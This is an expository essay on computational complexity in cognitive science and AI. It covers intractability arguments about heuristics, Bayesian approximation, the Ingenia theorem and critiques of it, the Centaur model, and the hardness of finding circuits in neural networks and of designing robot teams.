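| Physical processes in the brain produce the answer without computing it | No known physical system solves NP-hard problems fast, and claims about soap bubbles and folding proteins failed |
| The calculation is unconscious, or spread across a neural network | NP-hardness applies to every algorithm, whatever it looks like |
| Evolution or learning did the work beforehand | People understand endlessly many new sentences and scenes, so stored answers would run out |
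| People use a heuristic | The heuristic computes a different function |
| People approximate within a stated bound | For many functions, that is intractable too |

The most interesting reply concerns evolution. Natural selection could have found a good method in advance, but a person still has to run it on each new input, and the hardness results apply to running it. Only a complete table of answers would avoid this, and no table covers sentences nobody has yet uttered.

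Van Rooij and colleagues do accept one sense of "as if". People might match the optimal function on the inputs they normally meet and depart from it elsewhere, just as a bird flies well in ordinary air and badly in a violent storm. The theorist then has to restrict the theory to those normal inputs, as Wareham's method requires. They also allow an intractable function to serve as a working hypothesis in the meantime.

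### Where would the simple rules come from?

Gigerenzer's school seems to have followed this advice already. In its theory, the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules, each suited to certain situations, and does not compute an optimum. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), including Wareham, grant that each rule is easy to apply but ask how the toolbox came to fit its environment.

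In their model, an environment is a list of situations. Each situation has events that are present or absent, and some actions that are satisfactory. A rule is an ordered series of cues, each with an action attached. It takes the action attached to the first cue that is present, or a default action if none is. Another rule of the same form selects which rule to use. The quality of a toolbox of these rules is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action, so a toolbox that succeeds in two situations out of four scores 0.5.

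With ten possible actions and 40 events, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. A large search space does not by itself prove that a problem is hard, so Rich and colleagues also give a reduction. It shows that, for any fixed score above zero, finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches that score is NP-hard.

Finding a good toolbox remains intractable even with a promise that one exists, so it doesn't help to object that the real environment surely permits one. Nor does it help to object that toolboxes evolved gradually, as the environment changed by one event, situation or action at a time. If each small adjustment were easy, one could build up any environment piece by piece, adjusting the toolbox at every step, and so solve the whole problem fast, which the result rules out.

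This undercuts Gigerenzer and his colleagues' argument that NP-hardness rules out Bayesian models, because their own theory requires evolution or learning to have solved an NP-hard problem. Rich and colleagues call the toolbox theory "crucially incomplete", not false. But they go too far in suggesting that, without a further explanation, a good toolbox would have required "truly extraordinary luck". The theorem rules out an adaptive process that succeeds in every possible environment, but humans only needed one that succeeded in theirs, which may have been among the easy cases.

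The same question arises for other theories that limit what a mind has to compute. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh treat people as behaving optimally, where optimal means the best that a mind with their limits can do. This answers the complaint that rational models ignore computational limits, but something must still find the best program for a limited mind. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that resource rationality, a related family of theories, only moves the intractability to evolution.

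### When approximation does work

Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, collected the known conditions under which probabilities in a Bayesian network can be approximated quickly, and added some of his own. Before any evidence is observed, fewer than 20,000 random samples from the network are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many variables the network has.

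However, once even one variable has been observed, no fast method can guarantee an error below one half in general, unless P = NP. Answering "0.5" every time already guarantees an error of at most one half.

Sampling becomes feasible again if the evidence was not too improbable beforehand. The simplest method generates possible states of the world and discards those that contradict the evidence, so if the evidence had a one-in-a-hundred chance, about one sample in a hundred is kept. Sampling is also feasible if there are few observations, no probability attached to the variables in question is close to zero, and the tolerated error is not tiny.

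These conditions differ from the ones that make exact calculation fast, so approximation does help. Kwisthout and van Rooij give a case in which it is necessary. The task is to find the explanation that is best in the most possible worlds, where a world is one setting of the unobserved variables. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a world at random and finds the best explanation in it, then takes a majority vote. It is fast if treewidth is low, each variable has few values and the unobserved variables seldom change which explanation is best. Exact calculation remains intractable under those conditions.

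The authors think such results show why a theory has to state its restrictions, since approximation works in some networks and fails in others. A Bayesian modeller can read the same results as a rescue of the Bayesian approach, because the conditions don't replace probability theory, the algorithms are the samplers that modellers had already proposed, and every scientific theory has a limited domain.

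The modeller's reading is fair for small problems but harder to defend for perception. If an image has thirty independent details, each with an even chance of being present, any particular pattern of them has a prior probability of about one in a billion, so a sampler that rejects mismatches would discard nearly everything it generated. A modeller of vision therefore needs some other restriction, such as low treewidth. Kwisthout and van Rooij support this restriction by analogy with machine learning, where low treewidth keeps systems from fitting noise in their data, and they suggest that human learning may avoid the same mistake. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that unobserved variables seldom change people's best explanation, but they know of no study that has confirmed this.

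## Is building human-level AI by learning intractable?

Scientists who look for theories of the mind are also solving a computational problem, which Wareham helped prove is hard. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich and colleagues imagine a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who wants to explain how a person or some other system behaves. The scientist has an error-free list of pairs, each recording a situation and what the system did in it, and must find a description that agrees with every pair, or answer "none" if there isn't one. The results are the same whether the description states which behaviours the system produces in each situation or specifies an algorithm that produces them.

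If descriptions can be any length, the problem is uncomputable for some description languages, meaning no algorithm solves it even with unlimited time. Roughly, this is because a longer description might still fit, however many have already failed. If descriptions can have at most K symbols, the scientist can in principle try them all, but there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary descriptions of up to 100 symbols. Rich and colleagues prove that for some languages no method is fast on every list. Once someone has found a description, checking it is easy if it runs fast, because one only has to compare its output with each pair.

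The problem remains intractable even if we ask for agreement with only half of the pairs, or assume that the system has few internal states and follows simple rules. Rich and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure will reliably produce good explanations, and they advise cognitive scientists to tolerate many different methods.

### From a scientist to an engineer

Three years later, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) used a similar model in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle arbitrary new problems as people can. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build such a system by machine learning.

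| | Dr. Conjectura (2021) | Dr. Ingenia (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Explain a system's behaviour | Build a program that behaves like people |
| Data | A given list of situation-behaviour pairs | Situation-behaviour pairs drawn at random from a distribution |
| Output | A description in a chosen language, of length at most K | A program in a chosen language, of length at most K |
| Standard | Agree with every pair on the list | Do slightly better than chance on new situations |

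The only documented links between Wareham and the AGI argument are this earlier model and the 2024 paper's citations of his work. *How hard is cognitive science?* makes no claim about AGI.

The 2024 paper's formal problem, called AI-by-Learning, represents a situation s as a string of n binary digits and a behaviour as a string of m binary digits. A distribution D determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s. A program that picks a behaviour at random in situation s is therefore human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|, the number of human-like behaviours divided by the number of possible ones.

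Given K and a way of sampling from D, the engineer has to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations s drawn from D. The functions δ and ε can be small, but neither can shrink too quickly. Each must stay above 1/nᵈ for some constant d once n is large enough.

Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like, so a random choice is human-like 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and both δ and ε equal 1/n, the engineer needs to succeed in only one attempt out of 100, and success means finding a program that behaves like a person 26 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow the engineer perfect data, any present or future learning method, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. The program can be fast to run, so the difficulty lies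 in finding it. Their Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable even under these conditions.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a number k and a way of sampling pairs of an n-digit binary string x and a binary digit y. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold. In the "perfect" case, an efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x. In the "chance" case, no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the probability exceeds 1/2 by at most about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

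The task is only to say which case holds. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would make it easy:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each digit y as the behaviour, so that chance is one half.
2. Run the supposed fast learner with K = k, and take the program it returns.
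3. Test the program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the first three steps and keep the best program. The learner may succeed only with probability δ(n), but if that is one in 100, then 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.
5. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

In the perfect case a good program exists, so in at least some of the runs the learner will find one that beats chance. In the chance case every program of length k fails, including any the learner returns. The procedure is therefore almost always right, and it is fast because the number of runs and tests grows only polynomially. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learner cannot exist, assuming that random numbers do not make NP-hard problems easy.

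The limit on length matters in the chance case, because a program longer than k might beat chance. The proof therefore does not establish whether learning is also hard for an engineer who accepts a program much longer than the shortest one that works. People who train very large neural networks often accept such programs.

### What van Rooij and colleagues infer

Van Rooij and colleagues draw two conclusions about AI. The first is that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a fast procedure that is certain to find it, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure.

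Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like but fails under careful testing. They reason that such systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning, because engineers can only use fast procedures or cut slow ones short. However much these systems improve, they will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". Van Rooij and colleagues extend this to individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each also deals with an unlimited range of situations. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by modelling the mind piece by piece, because if the pieces were easy to build and combine, the whole would be easy to build too.

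### Guerzhoy's objection

The theorem concerns a learner that must cope with any distribution that can be sampled efficiently, whereas human behaviour is a single distribution. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof switches between the two. The paper that presents the theorem introduces D as the distribution of what people do in various situations, but the reduction gives the learner whatever distribution a Perfect-vs-Chance problem contains. A learner might work well on human behaviour and fail on those other distributions. The paper's appendix, as Guerzhoy quotes it, requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution".

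If D can be anything, the proof can work, but AI-by-Learning is a misleading name for the general problem of learning from examples. Computer scientists have long known that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. If D is human behaviour, the name fits, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to AI-by-Learning.

The stronger requirement is standard in learning theory. Hirahara and Nanashima's *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* describes the field's usual model as requiring a learner to learn every function in a class on all example distributions. This requirement is sensible for a general-purpose learning method, but an engineer who wants to imitate people doesn't need to meet it.

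Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so one could replace "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet" and prove that this is intractable too. Yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. A defender could answer that ImageNet pictures have a limited size, whereas the theorem is about how difficulty grows with input size. That answer doesn't work for Guerzhoy's other example, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. The same substitution would make this intractable, although it is easy for pictures of any size.

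He also compares the argument to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability is NP-hard in general, when that problem might be an easy one with only two variables in each clause. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the pictures people look at have regularities that random dots lack.

Learning methods can exploit such structure through their inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. For example, the architecture of convolutional networks suits natural images, so they learn from such images much more easily than a method with no preferences would. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable bias exists for human behaviour as a whole. Guerzhoy argues that a proof of intractability would have to rule out such a bias.

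The proof might be repaired by finding human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, such as encryption. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key that they use only once, no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that withholding the key makes the learning problem unnatural, and that training data could include the intermediate steps of a calculation or code for the algorithm. Such cases would also have to make up a large part of what people do, because AI-by-Learning measures average success over situations drawn from D. If they are rare, a program can fail on every encrypted message and still pass easily.

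Van Rooij and colleagues appear not to have published a reply, but some passages in their 2024 paper bear on the objection. They write that the engineer's ideal conditions yield "a reliable lower-bound on the real-world complexity" of the task. Perfect data does make the engineer's job easier, but Guerzhoy points out that an arbitrary distribution may make it harder, so the two changes together do not give a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues also note that people can produce endlessly many new thoughts and, with pen and paper, compute anything that is computable. That might suggest that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases, but it doesn't show how often people behave in those ways. The requirement that D be efficiently sampleable doesn't help much either, since many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour meet it.

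I think Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claim that van Rooij and colleagues proved that AGI through learning is intractable. The objection does not show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

### No cost at any particular size

Even a version of the theorem about human behaviour would not show when human-level AI could be built. Like the theorems about analogy, it would describe how the number of steps grows with n, which does not determine the number at any one value of n. A method that needs 2^(n/1000) steps takes only 1,024 steps at n = 10,000, but about 10³⁰ at n = 100,000. A method that needs n¹⁰ steps is polynomial, and so tractable by definition, yet it takes 10⁴⁰ steps at n = 10,000. Forecasting anything about the next few decades would require knowing how large human situations are and how quickly the number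 of steps rises over that range, and the Ingenia Theorem provides neither.

Two of the argument's proponents, van Rooij and Guest, nevertheless write in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The preprint says that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. The version published in a psychology journal in June 2026 says "cannot realistically" and limits the claim to behaviour across all domains.

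### Do existing systems fail to beat chance?

Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of performing slightly better than chance. Centaur, a language model meant to predict what a person will choose next, offers a partial test of this claim. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical commentary, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological tasks.

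In one of these, the two-step task, people repeatedly choose between two options, and each choice leads to another pair of options that may bring a reward. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives an average prediction error of 0.51 for Centaur and 0.588 for a model that psychologists designed for the task. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person made. Centaur therefore gave people's choices a typical probability of about 60 per cent and the specialised model about 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

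Sixty per cent is better than chance, and an ordinary training run achieved it. But the comparison with AI-by-Learning is loose, because people in these tasks could choose either option, so neither choice is unlike a human's. The score may also be closer to the maximum than it sounds, since people's choices are partly random.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) could match a reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur in predicting the behaviour of new participants. Larger models still did better on tasks outside the training data, and those tasks are more relevant to a claim about general intelligence.

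Centaur is much less convincing at behaving like a person than at predicting one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compares the two abilities. In one task, the rewards switch without warning, and people typically respond by reversing their choices. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the general language model it was built from, but when each model made its own choices, the general model's reversals looked more human. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur predicted people less accurately than a specialised model and stuck with outdated rules too often.

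*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reports other researchers' finding that Centaur's predictions often still fit people's choices when the task instructions are missing or misleading. A person would need those instructions. The paper concludes that Centaur matches people's outputs without arriving at them the way people do.

These criticisms support part of the "decoy" claim, because a system that looked human-like in one test looked much less so in others. But they don't show that the system failed to beat chance. Van Rooij and Guest concede in a footnote to their preprint that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". They deny only that this extends to all domains.

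The low standard is also easy to meet in practice. Suppose behaviours are strings of 100 binary digits, and in each situation a million of them are human-like. A random guess is then human-like with probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. A chatbot that responds as a person might in just one situation out of a thousand does far better. Strictly speaking, no single system can pass or fail a standard that concerns ever larger n, but at any fixed size it is hard to see how today's systems could fall short. A program can also be "wrong in exponentially many situations" and still be right in nearly all of them. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ situations, so a program that is right in 99 per cent of them is still wrong in about 10²⁸.

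### Capable without being human-like

The 2024 paper predicts that systems built in the next few decades will not be human-like or human-level. These are different properties, and recent progress is mainly relevant to the second. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Aaronson reported that, in the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s.

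Both achievements make it hard to argue that these systems only appear capable, though neither shows that they think or make mistakes as people do, so they could still be decoys in that sense. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that programming and mathematics are limited domains, whereas people can turn from playing chess to wondering why their opponent left angry.

AI-by-Learning, however, is the problem of finding a program whose behaviour matches what people do. Engineers can also train a system by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives. A system that learns to prove theorems this way must produce correct proofs, whether or not any person would have written them.

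## How hard is it to explain a neural network or design a robot team?

Engineers can train a capable neural network without knowing how it works. They can read every number in it, but a large network has billions, and few of them mean anything alone. Many researchers therefore look for circuits, which are parts of the network that by themselves account for some behaviour of the whole, such as recognising a stop sign. If each ability depends on a small part, people could study, repair or remove that part, for instance to make a system safer.

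Automated methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another, and some of the circuits they find match the network on test examples but fail elsewhere. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how much of this difficulty comes from the problems themselves. The paper extends their 2024 conference paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. The machine-learning conference ICLR chose the 2025 version for a spotlight presentation, according to Wareham's page at Memorial University of Newfoundland.

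### What counts as a circuit

Adolfi and colleagues study multi-layer perceptrons, which pass signals forward through layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before, adds a fixed number called its bias, and passes on the result if it is positive. The output neuron gives 0 or 1. Write M(x) for the output of the whole network M on input x, and C(x) for the output when only the neurons in a set C remain. Four of the paper's problems are:

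1. Local sufficient circuit: given M, an input x and a limit u, find a set C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x).
2. Global sufficient circuit: given M and u, find a set C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x) for every possible input x.
3. Circuit ablation: given M, x and u, find at most u neurons whose removal changes the network's output on x.
4. Circuit patching: given M, an input y, a set X of other inputs and a limit u, find at most u neurons that can impose the output M(y). If these neurons keep the values they have on y while the rest of the network processes any input in X, the output must be M(y).

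A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient, but it is not always the smallest sufficient circuit in the network. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and three neurons between the inputs and the output. Neurons P and Q copy the first input, and R copies the second. The output neuron counts P's signal twice and gives 1 if the total is at least 2, so the whole network's output always equals the first input.

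| Middle neurons kept | Total on input (1,1) | Total on input (1,0) | Sufficient for (1,1)? | Sufficient for all inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| P and Q | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| P | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Q and R | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Q | 1 | 1 | No | No |

Even in this network, the question of which neurons are responsible for an output has several reasonable answers. On input (1,1), P alone is a minimal circuit, and so is the pair Q and R. A researcher who tested only that input might choose Q and R, which give the wrong output on (1,0). Removing P from the full network does not change the output on (1,1), because Q and R still add up to 2. Changing it requires removing P together with Q or R. But if P is held at its value from (1,1) while the network processes (0,0), the output switches from 0 to 1.

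### Which questions are intractable

| What one looks for | For one input, or a given set | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Few neurons that can impose an output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Few neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
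| Sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Polynomial time | Open |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP, so one can translate it into satisfiability and use the solvers engineers have refined for that problem, which often work well in practice. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ have the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", and researchers believe the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP. Checking a circuit on one input takes one run, but checking it on every possible input to a network with 100 binary input units takes about 10³⁰ runs.

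The first four problems stay hard even when the network has few layers and the wanted set of neurons is small. The sufficient circuit problem stays hard even if the network also has few inputs, few outputs, and small weights and biases. The proof does require wide layers, because a network with few layers, all of them narrow, has few neurons, and one can try every subset. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets.

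Approximation helps little. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and fast algorithms cannot guarantee getting arbitrarily close in percentage terms. The percentage result does not by itself rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary. For sets of neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit, fast algorithms cannot guarantee a size within any fixed multiple of the smallest. Counting the sufficient circuits, which would show how likely a search is to find one by chance, is also intractable.

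### Hiding a social network inside a neural network

The proof for sufficient circuits is a reduction from Clique, the problem of deciding whether a group contains k people who all know one another. The reduction turns a list of acquaintances into a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. The input switches on all the person neurons. A pair neuron fires only if the neurons for both people fire, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k−1)/2 pair neurons fire.

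Suppose k is 4, so the output needs six active pairs, and the circuit may have at most 12 neurons: the input, the output, six pairs and four people. Any circuit that reproduces the output must contain at least six pair neurons and the neurons of everyone in those pairs. Six pairs involve at least four people, and the limit leaves room for exactly four, so those four must all know one another. Conversely, any four people who all know one another give such a circuit, so a fast method for finding circuits would also solve Clique fast.

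The network has four layers no matter how many people there are, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. Because Clique is W[1]-hard when parameterized by k, restricting the problem to small circuits and shallow networks does not make it fixed-parameter tractable.

### Settling for one breaking point

A minimal circuit needs every one of its neurons. Adolfi and colleagues relax this to quasi-minimality, which requires only that a sufficient circuit contain at least one neuron, the breaking point, whose removal breaks it. In the small network, P and Q form a quasi-minimal circuit on (1,1) with P as the breaking point, even though Q is unnecessary.

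Finding one is easy. If we remove the neurons one at a time, in any order, some single removal must break the network, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not. We can find such a removal by repeatedly testing the halfway point, then searching the later half if the reduced network still works and the earlier half if it doesn't. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. As with segmentation, the problem is tractable even though the search space is enormous.

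However, the result depends on the order of removal. In the small network on (1,1), removing Q and R first leaves P, while removing P first leaves Q and R.

Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of existing methods. An algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it works well for finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can be useful, but they can also contain many superfluous neurons and vary with the settings of the analysis, which is roughly what experimenters report. The explanation is plausible, though part of it doesn't depend on complexity theory. A circuit chosen to match a network on some inputs may fail on others because nobody tested them. The hardness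 result also implies that no fast method can remove this risk for every network.

### From constructed networks to trained ones

The theorems cover multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain such perceptrons, so the results also bear on attempts to find circuits in them neuron by neuron. Methods that work with larger units need a separate analysis.

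All the hardness results are worst-case. Adolfi and colleagues write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis "captures a lower bound on real-world complexity". This is backwards, because the worst case is an upper bound on how hard real networks can be, and trained networks might all be easier than one built to encode a list of acquaintances. They allow for this but add that the available evidence is against it. That evidence is largely that existing methods perform badly, and a better method might succeed on the same networks. Training might also give networks many redundant circuits, which would make it easier to find one, but researchers would then have to decide which of several competing explanations to believe.

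### Working around the hardness

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the most direct response so far in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use verifiers, programs that can prove a network has some property for every input in a continuous region. Their algorithm removes components one at a time, as earlier methods do, but keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a small region around each example. They compared it with a version that tests sampled inputs instead of using a verifier.

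| Images | Sampling: seconds | Sampling: circuit size | Sampling: share of circuits that hold throughout the region | Proof: seconds | Proof: circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 | 15.8 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 | 29.6 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 0.01 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 | 6.8 |

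Sizes are in neurons for the digits and in convolutional filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern) for the rest. All the circuits found by proof hold throughout their regions and are only slightly larger, but each takes up to about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen examples, which is more than the local problem requires but far less than the global one does.

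An algorithm that removes components one at a time can stop before it reaches a minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which two components cancel each other out, so removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not. They also identify conditions under which adding components never breaks a faithful circuit, so the algorithm always ends with a minimal one.

Under the same conditions, they can also look for the smallest circuit by first finding small sets of components whose removal breaks the network's behaviour. In the three-neuron example on (1,1), these sets are {P, Q} and {P, R}. The smallest set that overlaps with both is {P}, which is also the smallest sufficient circuit. Finding the smallest overlapping set is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it. Even an incomplete collection of breaking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the circuit.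 In some runs, removing components one at a time gave a circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller circuit existed.

This does not contradict the NP-hardness result, because the method can still take too long on some networks. Current verifiers also cannot handle state-of-the-art models. But the experiments show that the method can find exact answers for particular small networks, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

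*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that the circuit a method finds can change when the example data change. It cites earlier work in which circuits changed considerably after researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour. A guarantee against such changes would make results more reproducible, but it would not reduce the complexity of finding a small circuit.

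*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which inputs can be removed from a system without changing its decisions. Even checking whether a single input is unnecessary is intractable when a compact program describes the system. This parallels the circuit results but doesn't confirm or extend them, since Simas treats the selection of internal circuits as a separate problem.

One of the examples shows how a system's structure can make a problem tractable even when it is hard in the worst case. The system is a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce the tree's predictions on 510 test images, but 15 are necessary to reproduce them on all 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. Simas proved that 15 are necessary without trying every input, by comparing the regions of input that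 reach the tree's 121 leaves, which form only 7,260 pairs.

### Designing and adapting teams

Wareham's engineering papers are about designing a system that does what its makers want, which comes before explaining it. The robotics papers on his page at Memorial University of Newfoundland deal with groups of reactive robots, which respond to what they currently sense without planning ahead. *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022) is about teams in general. *Swarm Control for Distributed Construction* (2023), written with de Haan, Vardy and van Rooij, is about robots that build something together. In a 2021 paper, he and Vardy also treated the robots' environment as something to design.

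A much simpler design problem shows how this kind of difficulty arises. Suppose an engineer has a catalogue of 1,000 types of robot, each able to do certain jobs, and wants the smallest team that covers every job. This problem, called Set Cover, is NP-hard. If a conjecture like the one behind W[1]-hardness is true, it is also not fixed-parameter tractable for the size of the team. There are already about 8 trillion possible teams of five. But the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of jobs. Ten jobs have only 1,024 combinations, so the engineer can go through the catalogue once, recording the fewest robots that cover each combination, in about a million steps. Real teams are harder to design because robots also have to find their way around and can get in one another's way.

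The circuit paper reuses a proof from Wareham's 2022 paper on teams. The proof rules out three kinds of algorithm for NP-hard problems in general: those that are fast and right with high probability on every input, those that are always right and usually fast, and those that are fast and make only a few errors. Like Schöning's result about heuristics, it doesn't rule out fast algorithms that make many errors but only on a very small fraction of inputs.

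Wareham has applied the same methods to software built from components, in papers with de Haan and Sweers, including the problem of adapting a system when requirements change. In the catalogue example, adapting is no easier than starting afresh, for the reason Rich and colleagues gave about toolboxes of rules. An engineer who could always update the smallest team quickly after adding one job could also build it quickly from nothing, by adding the jobs one at a time.

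### Learning from demonstration

An engineer can also show a robot what to do and let an algorithm derive a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. In *Exploring Viable Algorithmic Options for Learning from Demonstration* (2022), Wareham used parameterized complexity to assess how difficult this approach is.

Whether the task is hard depends heavily on what form the policy may take. If the policy can be a table of stored examples, the algorithm only has to copy the demonstrations, but the table gives no action for a new situation. If the policy may use only a few of the robot's sensors, they must include one that distinguishes any two situations with different demonstrated actions. Choosing the sensors is a covering problem much like choosing the team, and Simas notes that selecting inputs this way from a list of examples is NP-complete.

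A small total number of sensors makes the problem manageable. For the 510 digit images, Simas tried all 65,536 combinations of the 16 blocks. Limiting the policy to a few sensors helps less, because the number of combinations to try still grows as a power of the total number of sensors, with an exponent that depends on the limit.

This problem resembles Dr. Conjectura's more than Dr. Ingenia's, since the policy must agree with every example on a fixed list. Like the Ingenia Theorem, however, it limits the size of the answer. An engineer who accepts a policy that reads every sensor doesn't have to search for a combination of sensors, but the policy may then need more demonstrations to work well in new situations.
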